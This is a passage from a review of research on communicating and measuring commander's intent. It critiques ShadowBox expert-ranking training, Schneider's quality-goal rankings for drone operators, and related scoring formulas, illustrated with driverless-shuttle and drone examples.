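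Shattuck and Woods partly agree with the principle behind this objection. They argue that a statement of intent should define a range of acceptable solutions and let local actors choose among them. They found that the method sections in the study were often very specific, prescribing a course of action that is of little use once something unexpected prevents it. Yet they also want subordinates to respond as the supervisor would, and their scoring reflects that.

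A practical argument for the stricter standard is that companies plan around what they expect neighbouring companies to do, so an unexpected decision can cause confusion even if it serves the commander's purpose. Stewart accepts that close matching helps coordination, but warns that it can suppress subordinates' creativity.

Stewart suspects that the scoring reflects an American habit of treating intent as guidance towards a particular solution, whereas the British treat it more as a boundary. He calls this interpretation speculative. He cites an analysis by the psychologist Gary Klein of 35 intent statements from US Army exercises. Only eight mentioned higher-level goals, which Klein thought might be because the exercises did not simulate any higher headquarters. More than a third of the statements' content concerned the plan itself, which appeared elsewhere in the orders. In another survey,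 30 British and 30 American officers chose what mattered most to them as commanders. More than 80% of the British chose the higher commander's intent, and none chose the assigned task. Among the Americans, about 40% chose the intent and about 30% chose the task.

A later study could test both standards with little extra work. Before watching the recordings, each battalion commander would name a preferred response, list other acceptable ones and say what would make a response unacceptable. Researchers could then report how many subordinates chose the preferred response and how many stayed within the limits.

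### Ranking the options instead

Asking people to rank several courses of action also avoids a simple pass or fail. Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, did this in a simulated law enforcement task and used the correlation between the commander's and subordinates' rankings as the measure of agreement. A common formula for such a correlation is:

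rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of options. Suppose a commander ranks the bridge first, the tunnel second, waiting at the junction third and flying home fourth, and a crew gives the same ranking except that it puts the tunnel ahead of the bridge. Two options are each one place out, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ 60, or 0.8, although the crew would fail if judged only on its first choice.

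Winner and colleagues compared intent statements that gave a preference for specific actions with ones that gave the values for deciding between actions. When missions changed unexpectedly, the values led to more agreement between commanders and subordinates. This supports Shattuck and Woods's complaint about overly specific methods. These values resemble what Schneider calls quality goals, since they tell people what to favour when they can't have everything. But a ranking doesn't record the reasons behind it, so the crew that merely wants clear weather could rank the options exactly as the commander does.

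### Training leaders and subordinates together

All four battalion commanders told Shattuck that the exercise was worthwhile. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, later developed a pocket-sized folding card designed for leaders to use in spare minutes in the field. The card guides a company commander through a discussion with subordinates. The commander describes a scenario, asks "what if" questions, and has subordinates explain the thinking behind their answers. They then discuss whether the answers fit the commander's intent. Subordinates learn what their own leader wants, whereas other training uses experts' answers as the reference.

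Orvis and colleagues tried it with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Each team discussed one tactical and one social scenario for 45 to 75 minutes. Before and after, everyone completed a questionnaire that measured how closely subordinates' answers matched their leader's. Agreement rose significantly, and 70% of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent.

The evaluation had no control group, so some of the gain could have come from answering the same questionnaire twice or from an hour's conversation on any subject. The researchers put some teams together at random and picked a leader for the day. Strangers have more to learn about one another than members of a real company do, so the gain may be smaller in established units. Agreement would also rise if leaders moved towards their subordinates' views, which may be useful but doesn't mean the subordinates learned the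 leader's intent. The soldiers never had to decide what to do after a plan failed, so the evaluation doesn't show that the training would improve the decisions that Shattuck and Woods tested.

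## Training with written scenarios and expert rankings: ShadowBox

Orvis and colleagues' discussion card works only if the leader is there to respond to each answer. Experts who can teach this way are scarce and expensive, and some can't explain how they make decisions. The ShadowBox training method replaces the expert in the room with a record of what several experts chose and why. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised it for a 2008 master's thesis to prepare firefighters for unusual events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. He and Gary Klein, who analysed the US Army intent statements, later adapted it to work without an instructor.

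Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, describe the steps:

1. The trainee reads a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points.
2. At each one, the trainee ranks a few options, typically three to six. These may be actions, goals, signs to watch or information to seek.
3. The trainee writes down the reasons for the ranking.
4. The trainee sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options, with a summary of their reasons.
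5. The trainee writes down what the experts noticed that he or she had missed.

### A decision point for a remote supervisor

Suppose a trainee is learning to supervise driverless shuttle buses from a control room. In the scenario, a shuttle has stopped at roadworks. Cones block its lane, and a worker is waving from beside the other lane, which oncoming traffic also uses. The shuttle can't interpret hand signals, so it has asked for help. Two trainees rank four options:

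| Option | Panel | First trainee | Second trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shuttle stopped and check the oncoming lane on its cameras | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Send it round the cones now | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Send it by another route | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Keep it stopped until a technician arrives | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The first trainee writes that the worker can see the road better than any camera. The panel's reasons are that the worker may be waving to a car behind the shuttle, and that the shuttle, once moving, won't react if the worker signals it to stop. One expert prefers another route because the signals could change while the shuttle passes the cones. The trainee then writes, "I assumed the signal was for us and would stay the same."

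Klein and Borders score only the first choice:

match score = decision points where the trainee's first choice is the panel's ÷ all decision points in the scenario

The first trainee gets no credit at this decision point. If the scenario has four decision points and this trainee matches the panel at two of the other three, the score is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.50.

This method leaves out most of the ranking. The second trainee gets full credit for the first choice, even though that trainee's ranking has a correlation of only 0.2 with the panel's, compared with 0.8 for the first trainee. The score also doesn't include the written reasons, which Klein and Borders read informally but left out of their analysis. A trainee who picks the panel's option for a bad reason therefore counts as a match, like the company commanders who did what their battalion commander wanted only because they had misread the situation.

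### Writing the scenarios

Scenario writers usually start by interviewing experienced people about difficult incidents. Klein's team interviewed 41 police officers and military personnel about dealing with civilians before its study of Marines. Months of interviews are impractical for many clients, so *Cognitive skills training* (Klein, Borders and colleagues, 2018) suggests asking an expert to invent the "scenario from hell", which provides a story and shows what makes the job hard.

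The team first built scenarios around the attitudes it wanted to change, but the decision points tended to have obvious right answers, and trainees "learned to game the exercise". The team now starts with a dilemma and uses some of the weaker options to represent common misconceptions. In the shuttle example, someone who thinks the shuttle would obey a signal to stop will be drawn to "send it round the cones now", so choosing that option may reveal the misconception. Trainees also interpreted some options in ways the writers had not expected, so the team recommends testing the options first.

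Questions about priorities, and especially about which signs to watch, distinguished highly skilled child welfare caseworkers from ordinary ones more sharply than questions about which action to take. When choosing between actions, caseworkers tried to follow the official guidelines. Similarly, if a shuttle company's rules require supervisors to stop and check, nearly all of them will rank that first, so asking which camera view matters most could reveal more about their skill.

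### What the three evaluations found

| | Fire officers | Marines | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the experts' answers | 14 | 29 | 30 |
| Did not see them | 15 | 31 | No such group |
| Length of training | One day | About 3 hours | 47 minutes on average |
| First scenario, with feedback | Not used | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Fourth scenario, with feedback | 86.9 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Fourth scenario, without feedback | 73.6 | 0.44 | – |
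| Published improvement | 18% | 28% | 21% |

Hintze compared 29 newly promoted fire officers with a panel of 14 officers who had at least 15 years' experience. The control group worked through the same four scenarios but got no expert feedback. On the last scenario, the trained officers did much better than the control group, by about 1.4 standard deviations as calculated from the published test result. But Hintze did not adjust for starting scores, so the trained officers may have been better from the outset. He also led a classroom discussion, and his teaching may have contributed to the difference.

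Klein and Borders left out the discussion when they tested 59 Marines (their reported group sizes add up to 60). The scenarios involved encounters with civilians, such as calming a crowd after Marines had accidentally shot three children. The control group ranked the same options and wrote down their reasons, but never saw the panel's answers.

The Marines who saw the panel's answers improved from 0.46 to 0.59, a 28% gain over their starting score. Klein and Borders also give 28% as these Marines' advantage over the control group, but the groups' averages, 0.59 and 0.44, imply 34%. Both percentages make the change in behaviour sound larger than it was. In a scenario with four decision points, these Marines' improvement amounts to about one extra match for every two people.

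The control group's average also seems to have fallen, from about 0.53 to 0.44, calculated from the figures Klein and Borders publish on how many Marines improved or declined and by how much. A harder final scenario can't explain this, because half of each group did the scenarios in reverse order. Chance or boredom may have contributed, as the control group spent three hours ranking options and writing reasons without feedback. Klein and colleagues now recommend no more than two scenarios in a session because the work is exhausting. If feedback kept the other Marines interested, part of the final gap between the groups reflects effort rather than better judgement.

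All the Marines who received feedback were at Camp Lejeune, while about half of the control group were at Camp Pendleton. Klein and Borders found no significant difference between the two bases.

The 30 soldiers, all new army officers, used the same scenarios on tablets. Their scores rose by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from almost nothing to about 20. The study had no control group and presented the scenarios in a fixed order, so practice or an easier last scenario could account for the gain. Klein and Borders reply that the first and last scenarios had produced similar scores among the Marines.

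The designs also can't show which part of the feedback helped. Klein and Borders believe that trainees learn mainly from the experts' reasons. To test this, they would need another group that saw the panel's rankings without the reasons.

None of the three evaluations tested retention, since everyone did the last scenario on the day of the training. None measured job performance either, and Klein and Borders say they don't know how well matching an expert panel's rankings translates into it. They later found that clients rarely have a clear measure of who does the job well.

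Two later projects fill small parts of these gaps. ShadowBox's *Critical Thinking in Child Welfare* reports an average improvement of 13% on tests taken before and after six months of group sessions, but mentions no control group. In Chemical Processing's *military training technique improves operator performance*, a trade-magazine report, operators of a simulated ethylene plant identified the root cause of problems 26% better after ShadowBox training and finished sooner. This kind of result is more convincing because a simulated fault has a real cause, regardless of what a panel prefers, but a brief magazine report is still weak evidence.

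Klein and Borders have a commercial interest in the method. Both work for companies that developed it, and one of those companies, ShadowBox LLC, has sold training since 2014. ShadowBox's marketing piece *Training Military Personnel to Be "Good Strangers"* counts 89 people as trained, but that total includes the control group. This is a good reason to want a replication by researchers who don't sell the method, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

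### Better judgement, or the panel's taste?

ShadowBox trainees enjoy trying to match the experts' rankings, which gets them to read the experts' reasons. The training also measures their success by how closely they match. A rising score shows that their rankings have moved closer to the panel's, which may be because their judgement has improved or because they have learned what the panel likes.

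In the Marine study, Klein and Borders started with eight experts and dropped five because their answers did not fit the approach they wanted to teach, which was to gain civilians' trust. They explain that these five had a lot of combat experience but little experience of cooperating with civilians. That is a sensible reason to leave them out of the teaching, but the remaining three were on the panel partly because they favoured building trust, so matching their answers can't show that building trust works better. A Marine could probably have raised his score just by picking whichever option built trust.

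The company ShadowBox responds that the method isn't meant to teach a right answer, that trainees can see a minority view when experts disagree, and that trainers don't encourage them to accept the experts' choices uncritically. This is a good defence of the teaching, but not of the scoring. When the experts disagreed, Klein and Borders scored the Marines on how well they matched the majority, which in a panel of three can be just two people. A trainee who found the third expert's reasons more convincing would get no credit.

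Partial credit would help. If two experts chose one option and the third chose another, the third expert's choice could earn half a point. Researchers could also check whether a trainee's first choice was one that every expert ranked last, since experts may agree more easily on what not to do.

Klein and Borders collected data that might separate learning from imitation. They asked participants what they would do themselves and what they thought the panel would do. The published scores come from the first question. Someone whose predictions improve while their own choices stay the same has learned the panel's preferences without adopting them. Klein and Borders report that many participants disagreed with the panel, but they don't publish a comparison of the two sets of answers.

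If both sets of answers improve, researchers still need to test trainees on a case where the usual rule fails. Suppose the panel has favoured stopping and checking in every earlier shuttle scenario, but in the final one the shuttle has stopped on a railway crossing. A trainee who understands why the panel wanted to check will move the shuttle off the track first, while one who has only learned that the panel likes caution will leave it there while checking the cameras.

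Klein and colleagues now warn clients against using ShadowBox to train and evaluate staff at the same time, because people who know they are being judged stop exploring. Some hospital trainers have moved away from scoring. Tallentire, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *Into the light*, describe sessions in Scotland where doctors watch an experienced colleague handle a case on video, pausing to discuss each stage. Instructors found that trainees could openly disagree with the expert on the screen, which is more awkward when they are criticising a fellow trainee in the room. Most of the written comments from 95 doctors were favourable, but the comments do not show whether the doctors made better decisions afterwards.

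### Marking answers in people's own words

A ranking can't reveal a trainee's good idea if the scenario's writers didn't list it. In a tactical decision game, which military leaders have used for centuries, players read about a situation and write their own orders. *Using Tactical Decision Games as a Cognitive Assessment and Development Tool* (Biggs and Anderson, 2025) describes five ways to evaluate the results. The table applies them to a shuttle trainee's answer: "Keep it stopped, check the oncoming lane, then go round the cones at walking pace."

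| Method | What the assessor does | Result for this plan |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | Shows what a complete plan contains | No score |
| Checkbox | Counts the required elements | 3 of 5, because it omits telling the passengers and what to do if the worker signals "stop" |
| Expert matching | Compares the choice with the experts' | A match if they would also check first |
| Cognitive probing | Changes the situation and asks what the trainee would do | A grade for the answer to "What if the video freezes halfway?" |
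| Expert debate | Has experts argue for rival plans | Comments, usually without a score |

Checkbox scores are easy to compare, but they measure completeness, so a trainee could tick every box and still send the shuttle out too soon. Expert matching is the easiest to automate, but it usually relies on a fixed list of options. To use it on a written plan, an assessor would have to decide which option the plan most resembles. Cognitive probing can expose someone who has picked the right plan without understanding it, but it takes an assessor's time, and two assessors may grade the same answer differently.

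Biggs and Anderson recommend moving through the five methods as trainees improve. Beginners would choose a single best option in scenarios where the experts agree, then move on to ranking all the options and to scenarios where the experts disagree. This seems reasonable, but Biggs and Anderson acknowledge that there is little evidence that decision games develop people's thinking, and that nobody knows how far the skills carry over to combat.

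They also point out that long service is a poor test of expertise in a new field. Some of the leading experts on drone warfare may be people with recent experience of the war in Ukraine.

### A Norwegian proposal for drone swarms

Stories can also prepare people to recognise when a machine will need more help. Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues (2024), in *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, propose this for Valkyrie, an experimental swarm of surveillance drones at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. They would vary the vignettes in complexity (how many elements there are and how they are related) and in dynamics (how fast those elements change). Their example uses a system with three tasks:

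| Complexity | Dynamics | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | All three tasks alone |
| High | Low | Tasks 1 and 2 alone |
| Low | High | Task 1 alone, task 2 with some help |
| High | High | Task 1 alone, task 2 with extensive help |

Trainees would first learn what the system can do in each kind of situation. They would then see how its need for help changes when one situation turns into another, such as when civilians appear near a military target. In the last phase, they would plan and carry out simulated missions, decide how closely to work with the drones, and get feedback on whether that decision succeeded. Some missions would become simpler again, so trainees would also practise handing work back to the drones.

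A ShadowBox scenario continues the same way whatever the trainee chooses, whereas these simulated missions would let trainees experience the consequences of their choices. But a shuttle supervisor who skips the check will usually get past the cones safely, and may conclude that checking is unnecessary. The experts' reasons for checking could correct that impression, so the two kinds of feedback would complement each other.

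ShadowBox LLC also offers tools for people who work with AI. ShadowBox's *Artificial Intelligence* describes one with questions about how a system works, how it fails, how to make it work and how its users get confused. The answers could supply topics for vignettes and misconceptions to offer as options, but the company gives no evidence that the tool improves understanding.

Stensrud and colleagues report no test of their training. Their proposed experiment would vary the automation and autonomy of a decision aid, and measure how well operators predict what will happen and how well they perform. It would not show whether the vignettes work, because it would not vary the training. To test the vignettes, researchers would have to give them to some operators and give others only instructions on the system, then compare how the two groups handle missions new to both.

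## Ranking priorities in mid-mission: a study of remotely piloted aircraft crews

A ShadowBox trainee ranks actions, but the same ranking can come from different priorities. One supervisor may keep a shuttle stopped to protect its passengers, another to avoid blocking oncoming traffic. Schneider, at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, had seven experienced operators rank the priorities themselves. He paused simulated drone missions several times and asked the operators to order nine priorities by their importance at that moment. The study first appeared in his 2020 dissertation and later in a journal article, *Assessing Quality Goal Rankings as a Method for Communicating Operator Intent* (Schneider, Miller and McGuirl, 2023).

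The purpose was to give machines information about how people want a job done. Clare, Cummings and colleagues point out in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that software that plans routes for unmanned vehicles typically uses only the factors its designers chose, with fixed weights. An auto-router that always gives fuel the same weight will plan the same detour around a storm whether the pilot is in a hurry or has all day. Schneider and Miller (2018), in *Operationalized Intent for Communication in Human-Agent Teams*, proposed giving such programs a ranked list of the operator's current priorities.

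### Quality goals and execution constraints

The proposed list contains quality goals, which are priorities about how to do the work, such as saving fuel. A second list contains execution constraints, which limit what the programs may do. A program can sacrifice one quality goal for another, but it can't sacrifice a constraint.

Schneider sets five conditions for a useful quality goal:

- At least one program in the system can change its behaviour in response to the goal.
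- The operator understands the goal and can say how important it is.
- The operator can tell it apart from the other goals.
- Programmers can express it in a form that a program can calculate with.
- The programs can go against it when something else matters more.

"Save fuel" meets all five conditions for our drone. The router can save fuel by choosing a shorter path or a lower speed, or use more if the pilot cares more about arriving soon. "Do a good job" fails because it doesn't help the router choose between paths.

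An operator can override a soft constraint, but nobody can override a hard one. "Do not descend below the minimum safe altitude" has to be soft, since otherwise the aircraft could never land. Each constraint also has a status. It is "normal" when it isn't affecting what the programs do, "enforced" when it is limiting them, and "overridden" when the operator has told them to ignore it. For example, the constraint against entering closed airspace is normal while the drone's route passes far from that airspace, and becomes enforced when a storm pushes the route up against the boundary.

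The distinction between constraints and quality goals is useful for handling safety. "Operate safely" works poorly as a quality goal because nobody would agree to rank it below another goal, and it is too vague for a program to act on. Schneider splits it into a constraint and a quality goal. The constraint, "Do not operate above critical thresholds", would stop the drone from running its engine hot enough to destroy it. The quality goal, "Avoid operation outside normal range", would keep the drone from straining its engine unless the pilot has a good reason to push it.

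The study tested only the quality goals, so it provides no evidence about whether operators can manage the list of constraints as well.

### How Schneider arrived at nine goals

Schneider began with a goal-directed task analysis, the method researchers use to write SAGAT questions. He read documents on how crews use the aircraft and interviewed current drone pilots. He extended the usual analysis by noting which quality goals mattered for each part of the job. For example, searching well matters when a crew is looking for a target but not when it is attacking one.

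The result was nine goals that covered the two most common missions, surveillance and close air support (attacking enemies who are near friendly troops). They included:

- custody, or keeping track of the target
- time on station, or staying in the area for as long as possible
- time on target, or arriving when planned
- manoeuvrability
- search efficacy
- mission effects
- the opportunity to attack again

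Several of these goals conflict. Staying in the area for a long time requires saving fuel, while arriving on time or manoeuvring quickly may require burning it. Schneider recommends using five to ten goals, because fewer would give the programs only a few simple ways to behave and more would start to strain an operator's memory.

The simulator had only two automated assistants, an autopilot and a warning system. Schneider wrote the goals for a future aircraft that would also have an auto-router and programs to manage its sensors, defences and weapons. No such assistant acted on the rankings during the study, so operators faced no consequences for ranking the goals carelessly.

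### Three missions with planned surprises

The operators were four pilots and three sensor operators from a Michigan Air National Guard squadron, and they averaged 1,489 hours of drone flying. Schneider wanted people with similar training and experience because they were likely to have similar mental models. The operators took part before or between shifts, in a relaxation room at their base.

A Reaper crew normally divides the work, but each participant controlled the whole simulated aircraft alone. An experimenter played the mission intelligence coordinator, who helps with video, messages and background information. The study therefore measured individual crew members' priorities rather than those of a crew working together.

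Because the control station was unfamiliar, each operator first had about an hour of training on every activity that would come up. Schneider told them that he was not assessing their performance and that they could ask to pause if they got lost in the controls. These steps made it less likely that changes in the rankings would reflect trouble with the equipment.

He built the missions from vignettes, which he drew from mission briefings, test scenarios, training simulations and published accounts of missions that had won crews awards. Each mission alternated between stable situations and planned disturbances:

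| Mission | Opening task | Main disturbances | Final task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a compound | New airspace restriction; an important person drives away; the group turns hostile | Carry out a strike |
| 2 | Search an area for targets | Generator failure; order to strike; loss of a crewed aircraft | Find the missing pilot |
| 3 | Get round a thunderstorm in time to meet a convoy | Obstruction on the road; lost radio link to the drone; firefight | Track two fleeing trucks |

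The disturbances resemble the roadblocks in CAST, but Schneider recorded how operators ranked their goals rather than scoring how well they dealt with the disturbances. He paused the simulation five to seven times per mission and had the operator drag the nine goals from one box on the screen into another, in order of importance. The pauses came at set points in the story rather than at set times because operators reached those points at different speeds. The operators produced 131 rankings in about 10.3 hours of simulated flight, or roughly one every five minutes.

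The study borrowed its pauses from SAGAT but kept the displays visible. Schneider explains that there was nothing to hide, since no display shows an operator's priorities. However, the displays do show the situation those priorities depend on. An operator who had missed a fuel warning could notice it during the pause and then move time on station up the list. The ranking would then describe what the operator wanted after looking again, which may differ from what they wanted just before the pause.

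The study also had no reference answer. Schneider wanted to represent the operators' priorities whether or not they suited the situation, so no ranking could be wrong. This avoids the confusion in the Wing study, where researchers marked pilots' statements about their own plans as errors, but it also means the rankings can't show whether an operator has good judgement.

### How far apart are two rankings?

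To compare two rankings, Schneider used a distance that he calls divergence:

divergence = 2 × (sum of absolute rank differences) ÷ (n² − (n mod 2))

Here n is the number of goals, and "n mod 2" is 1 if n is odd and 0 if it is even. The differences are absolute, so moving up three places counts the same as moving down three. With nine goals, the bottom of the fraction is 81 − 1, or 80. Reversing the whole list produces the largest possible sum of differences, 40, and therefore a divergence of 1.

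Suppose our drone pilot ranks nine goals while watching the road junction, and again after a convoy appears and the pilot receives an order to strike it. The goals are the seven listed above and two invented for this example, avoiding detection and protecting the aircraft's systems.

| Goal | Rank while watching | Rank after the order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Time on station | 2 | 5 | 3 |
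| Search efficacy | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Avoiding detection | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Manoeuvrability | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Protecting the aircraft's systems | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Mission effects | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Time on target | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Opportunity to attack again | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The differences add up to 20, so the divergence is 2 × 20 ÷ 80, or 0.5. The pilot's first priority is the same in both rankings, but the order of the others has changed a good deal.

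Two rankings drawn at random would have an average divergence of 0.67, not 0.5, which is important to remember when reading the results. Schneider used three thresholds to interpret the scores, and calculated how often chance would produce rankings at least as close as each:

| Example of a change in nine goals | Divergence | Chance that two random rankings are this close or closer |
|---|---|---|
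| Two neighbouring goals swap places | 0.05 | 0.002% |
| Two separate pairs of neighbours swap (minimum threshold) | 0.1 | 0.014% |
| First and fifth swap (top/middle threshold) | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| First and last swap (top/bottom threshold) | 0.4 | 6.4% |

The first probability follows from the number of possible rankings, and the other three are Schneider's. The thresholds mark only what is possible. If the divergence is below 0.4, one operator's first priority can't be the other's last, but two operators with a divergence above 0.4 may still agree about what comes first, as in the pilot's case.

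The choice of distance affects which rankings look similar. One alternative is rank correlation, which Winner and colleagues used to compare commanders with subordinates. The common version squares each difference, so one large move counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. If the first and last of nine goals swap, the rank correlation is −0.07, which suggests that the two rankings are unrelated, although their divergence is only 0.4. The pilot's two rankings are more similar than that pair by correlation (0.38) but less similar by divergence (0.5). Schneider chose not to square the differences because he had no evidence that large moves deserve extra weight.

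### Did priorities change during a mission?

The operators ranked the goals flexibly. Every goal received every rank from first to ninth at some point, except custody, which nobody put last. Some goals varied less than Schneider had hoped. The mission effects goal stayed near the top throughout, so its rank did little to distinguish one situation from another. Schneider suggests replacing it with the narrower "weapon effects". Time on station came first only once, probably because the missions were short and began with full fuel tanks.

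For each mission an operator flew, Schneider compared every pair of rankings the operator gave. The largest divergence was significantly above 0.4 across all operators and missions taken together. The median divergence, which is less sensitive to a single unusual ranking, was significantly above 0.2 in all 21 cases (seven operators flying three missions each). It was significantly above 0.4 in 12 cases, below 0.4 in one, and not clearly different from 0.4 in the other eight. No operator gave exactly the same ranking twice in one mission.

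The changes from one pause to the next followed no consistent pattern. Every operator had some changes above 0.2 and others at or below 0.1. Schneider concludes that priorities evolve over several changes in the situation, and may not shift much after any single one. But an operator's ranking can also change while their priorities stay the same.

### When the order means nothing

Schneider told the operators to put any goals that were irrelevant at the time at the bottom of the list, in any order. This spared them some pointless decisions, but the formula treats the order of those goals as if it were meaningful.

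Suppose the pilot has no use for four of the nine goals while watching the junction. Asked twice, the pilot ranks the top five identically but drags the other four across in a random order each time. The divergence will average 0.125, which is more than the 0.1 that Schneider set as his minimum threshold. It will exceed 0.1 in 54% of cases, even though nothing about the pilot's priorities has changed. These figures, and those in the table, are not Schneider's but follow from his formula:

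| Irrelevant goals, in random order | Average divergence | Largest possible divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

Many of the small changes between consecutive pauses could therefore be meaningless. The larger changes are harder to dismiss, because random order alone could produce a divergence above 0.4 only if at least six of the nine goals were irrelevant. Priorities also really change when goals become relevant or irrelevant during a mission. For example, the opportunity to attack again starts to matter once the crew has a target.

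Operators may also have ordered goals at random less often than assumed in the table. An operator who doesn't care about four of the goals might drag them across in the order they appear on the screen. If the screen always lists them in the same order, this would reduce meaningless changes in ranking within a mission, but it would also make different operators look more alike than they are.

The same weakness appears in research on search engines. In *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, Kumar and Vassilvitskii object that standard distances, including the one Schneider adapted, ignore how relevant each item is and whether a change happens near the top or the bottom. They propose adding weights. *A Weighted Generalization of the Graham-Diaconis Inequality for Ranked List Similarity* (2018) gives a formula that multiplies each difference by the item's weight, then divides the total by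 the weighted total for a complete reversal. If the pilot keeps the same top five and reverses the bottom four, the ordinary divergence is 0.2. With a weight of 1 for each of the top five and 0.1 for each of the bottom four, the weighted divergence is about 0.04.

Someone would have to choose those weights, and different weights would give a different answer. It would be simpler to let operators draw a line under the last goal that matters. Researchers could then treat the goals below it as tied, so that four irrelevant goals would each have a rank of 7.5 and their order could not affect the score.

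### Was it the disturbances?

Even a real change in priorities may be unrelated to the disturbance that came before it. Operators may get tired, become more familiar with the nine goals, or interpret one of them differently as the mission goes on. The study did not separately measure how much rankings drift on their own, which would require asking operators for two rankings while the situation stayed the same.

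The first mission could have shown whether the operators' priorities depended on the situation. If so, they should have returned to roughly their initial ranking when they went back to watching the same compound after dealing with the airspace restriction. But the next pause came only around the time the important person drove away.

In the third mission, one operator mistakenly ranked the goals twice in the same situation. Schneider left the second ranking out of a later analysis and doesn't report how much it differed from the first. One pair of rankings could not settle the question, but if every operator had repeated a ranking in every mission, there would have been 21 pairs. Researchers could then have compared how much rankings diverged with and without a disturbance between them. A further mission in which nothing unexpected happened would help separate the effect of the disturbances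 from that of time.

A disturbance can also leave priorities unchanged for good reasons. A generator failure may matter a great deal for a minute, until the operator resets the generator, so whether it appears in the rankings depends on when the pause comes.

### Did the operators agree with one another?

Designing an assistant for a role rather than for one person would require operators in the same situation to have similar priorities. Schneider tested whether they do by comparing the operators' rankings at 19 points in the three missions. At 17 of them, the rankings agreed significantly more than random rankings would. The other two points had rankings from only four operators.

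Agreement was still modest. Divergence was significantly above 0.2 at all 19 points. It was significantly above 0.4 at 12 of them, not clearly different from 0.4 at five, and below 0.4 at two. Schneider describes this as about an even chance that two operators would differ as much as if one had ranked the other's first priority last.

Operators seemed to agree more in familiar situations. At the start of the third mission, when the drone was on the wrong side of a thunderstorm with a deadline to meet, their rankings varied widely. Near the end, when they were supporting troops under fire and then pursuing the attackers, divergence was below 0.4. Schneider suggests that the operators had rarely encountered the first situation but knew the second well. This is some evidence that the rankings reflect shared experience, although he offered the explanation after seeing the results.

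Better-than-chance agreement is a low standard, because it requires only that people's rankings have something in common. Drone operators may agree that custody generally matters more than time on station, whatever is happening. Suppose they all put the same five goals in the top half of the list and the same four in the bottom half, but ordered each half at random. Any two rankings, whether from the same operator or different ones, would diverge by 0.325 on average, about half the divergence expected by chance, even though no operator was responding to the situation. An operator's two most different rankings in a mission could easily diverge by more than 0.4. The real rankings varied more than this, so the example doesn't describe them, but it shows that rankings can change within missions and agree between operators for reasons unrelated to events.

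A better comparison would use rankings from different points in the missions. If operators share a response to events, one operator's priorities after the order to strike should resemble a second operator's priorities after the order more than the second operator's priorities at the start. The 131 rankings could be used to test this, but the published analysis doesn't include the comparison.

Irrelevant goals can have the opposite effect, making operators appear to disagree more than they do. If two operators agree on which four goals are irrelevant but order them at random, the random ordering adds 0.125 to their divergence on average. Only about 0.325 of a 0.45 divergence would then come from disagreement over goals they cared about. Some of the 12 points above 0.4 might have fallen below it if the operators could have marked goals as irrelevant.

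### Twenty-one pairs from seven people

The statistical tests make these findings look more certain than they are. Seven operators form 21 pairs, and the tests treat the 21 divergences as independent. But each operator belongs to six of the pairs, so if one person misread the instructions and ranked the list in reverse, six divergences would rise together. The comparisons within missions have the same problem, because six rankings from one operator form 15 pairs. Researchers could avoid it by recalculating the results many times with different sets of operators, to see how much the results depend on who took part.

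Schneider then looked for the operators responsible for the disagreement. He scored how much each operator added to the divergence in each mission and left out the highest scorer, who was a different person each time. He also left out one operator's second mission because the simulator had failed. Without those 4 of the 21 flights, divergence was significantly above 0.4 at only 4 of the 19 points, not clearly different from 0.4 at 12, and below it at 3. He concludes that the remaining operators' intent is cohesive, meaning that they had similar priorities in similar situations.

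The simulator failure was a good reason to exclude a flight, but disagreement was not a good reason to exclude a person. Removing whoever disagrees most will usually make the rest of a group look more united. Schneider chose whom to remove after seeing the data, so the second analysis can't confirm that operators in general agree. It also has fewer pairs, so a result "not clearly different from 0.4" may mean only that the test was too weak to detect a difference.

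The scores did not consistently identify unusual people either. When Schneider removed the highest scorers and recalculated, the order of the remaining operators changed, so an operator who looks typical in one group can look unusual in another. He later wrote that the perspective of two of the excluded operators was "not wrong only different", which is a reason to keep them in a study of how much perspectives differ.

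Some of the disagreement may have come from differences between the operators' jobs. The three sensor operators said they rarely took part in close air support, and all three missions developed into it. A pilot might also care more about manoeuvring the aircraft, and a sensor operator more about keeping the target in view. Schneider doesn't report whether pilots agreed more with other pilots than with sensor operators. With four pilots and three sensor operators, he could hardly have tested this reliably.

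How closely operators' rankings need to agree depends on what the machine would do with them. Swapping two neighbouring goals can change which route a pilot wants, though Schneider assumed it hardly matters because it gives a divergence of only 0.05. Suppose one pilot ranks time on station third and time on target fourth, and another ranks them the other way round. If the auto-router can pass the storm by a slow route that saves fuel or a fast one that arrives on time, the first pilot would want the slow route and the second the fast one. Meanwhile, two pilots whose rankings differ by 0.5 might want the same route if they disagree only about weapons and searching. For a given decision, it would be more useful to measure how often operators put the two competing goals in the same order.

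### Does ranking create priorities as well as report them?

Schneider treats a ranking as a report of priorities the operator already has. But an operator who is busy following a car may never have compared mission effects with manoeuvrability, and might want both without feeling any conflict. The ranking screen doesn't allow ties, so the operator has to put one above the other, and the nine goals are in the researcher's words. The operator may therefore decide some of the order only while ranking the goals.

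Fracker's distinction between momentary awareness and the awareness people reach after reflection applies to intent too. An operator who uses the pause to study the displays and arrange nine goals may produce a more careful set of priorities than the one that guided their flying a moment earlier.

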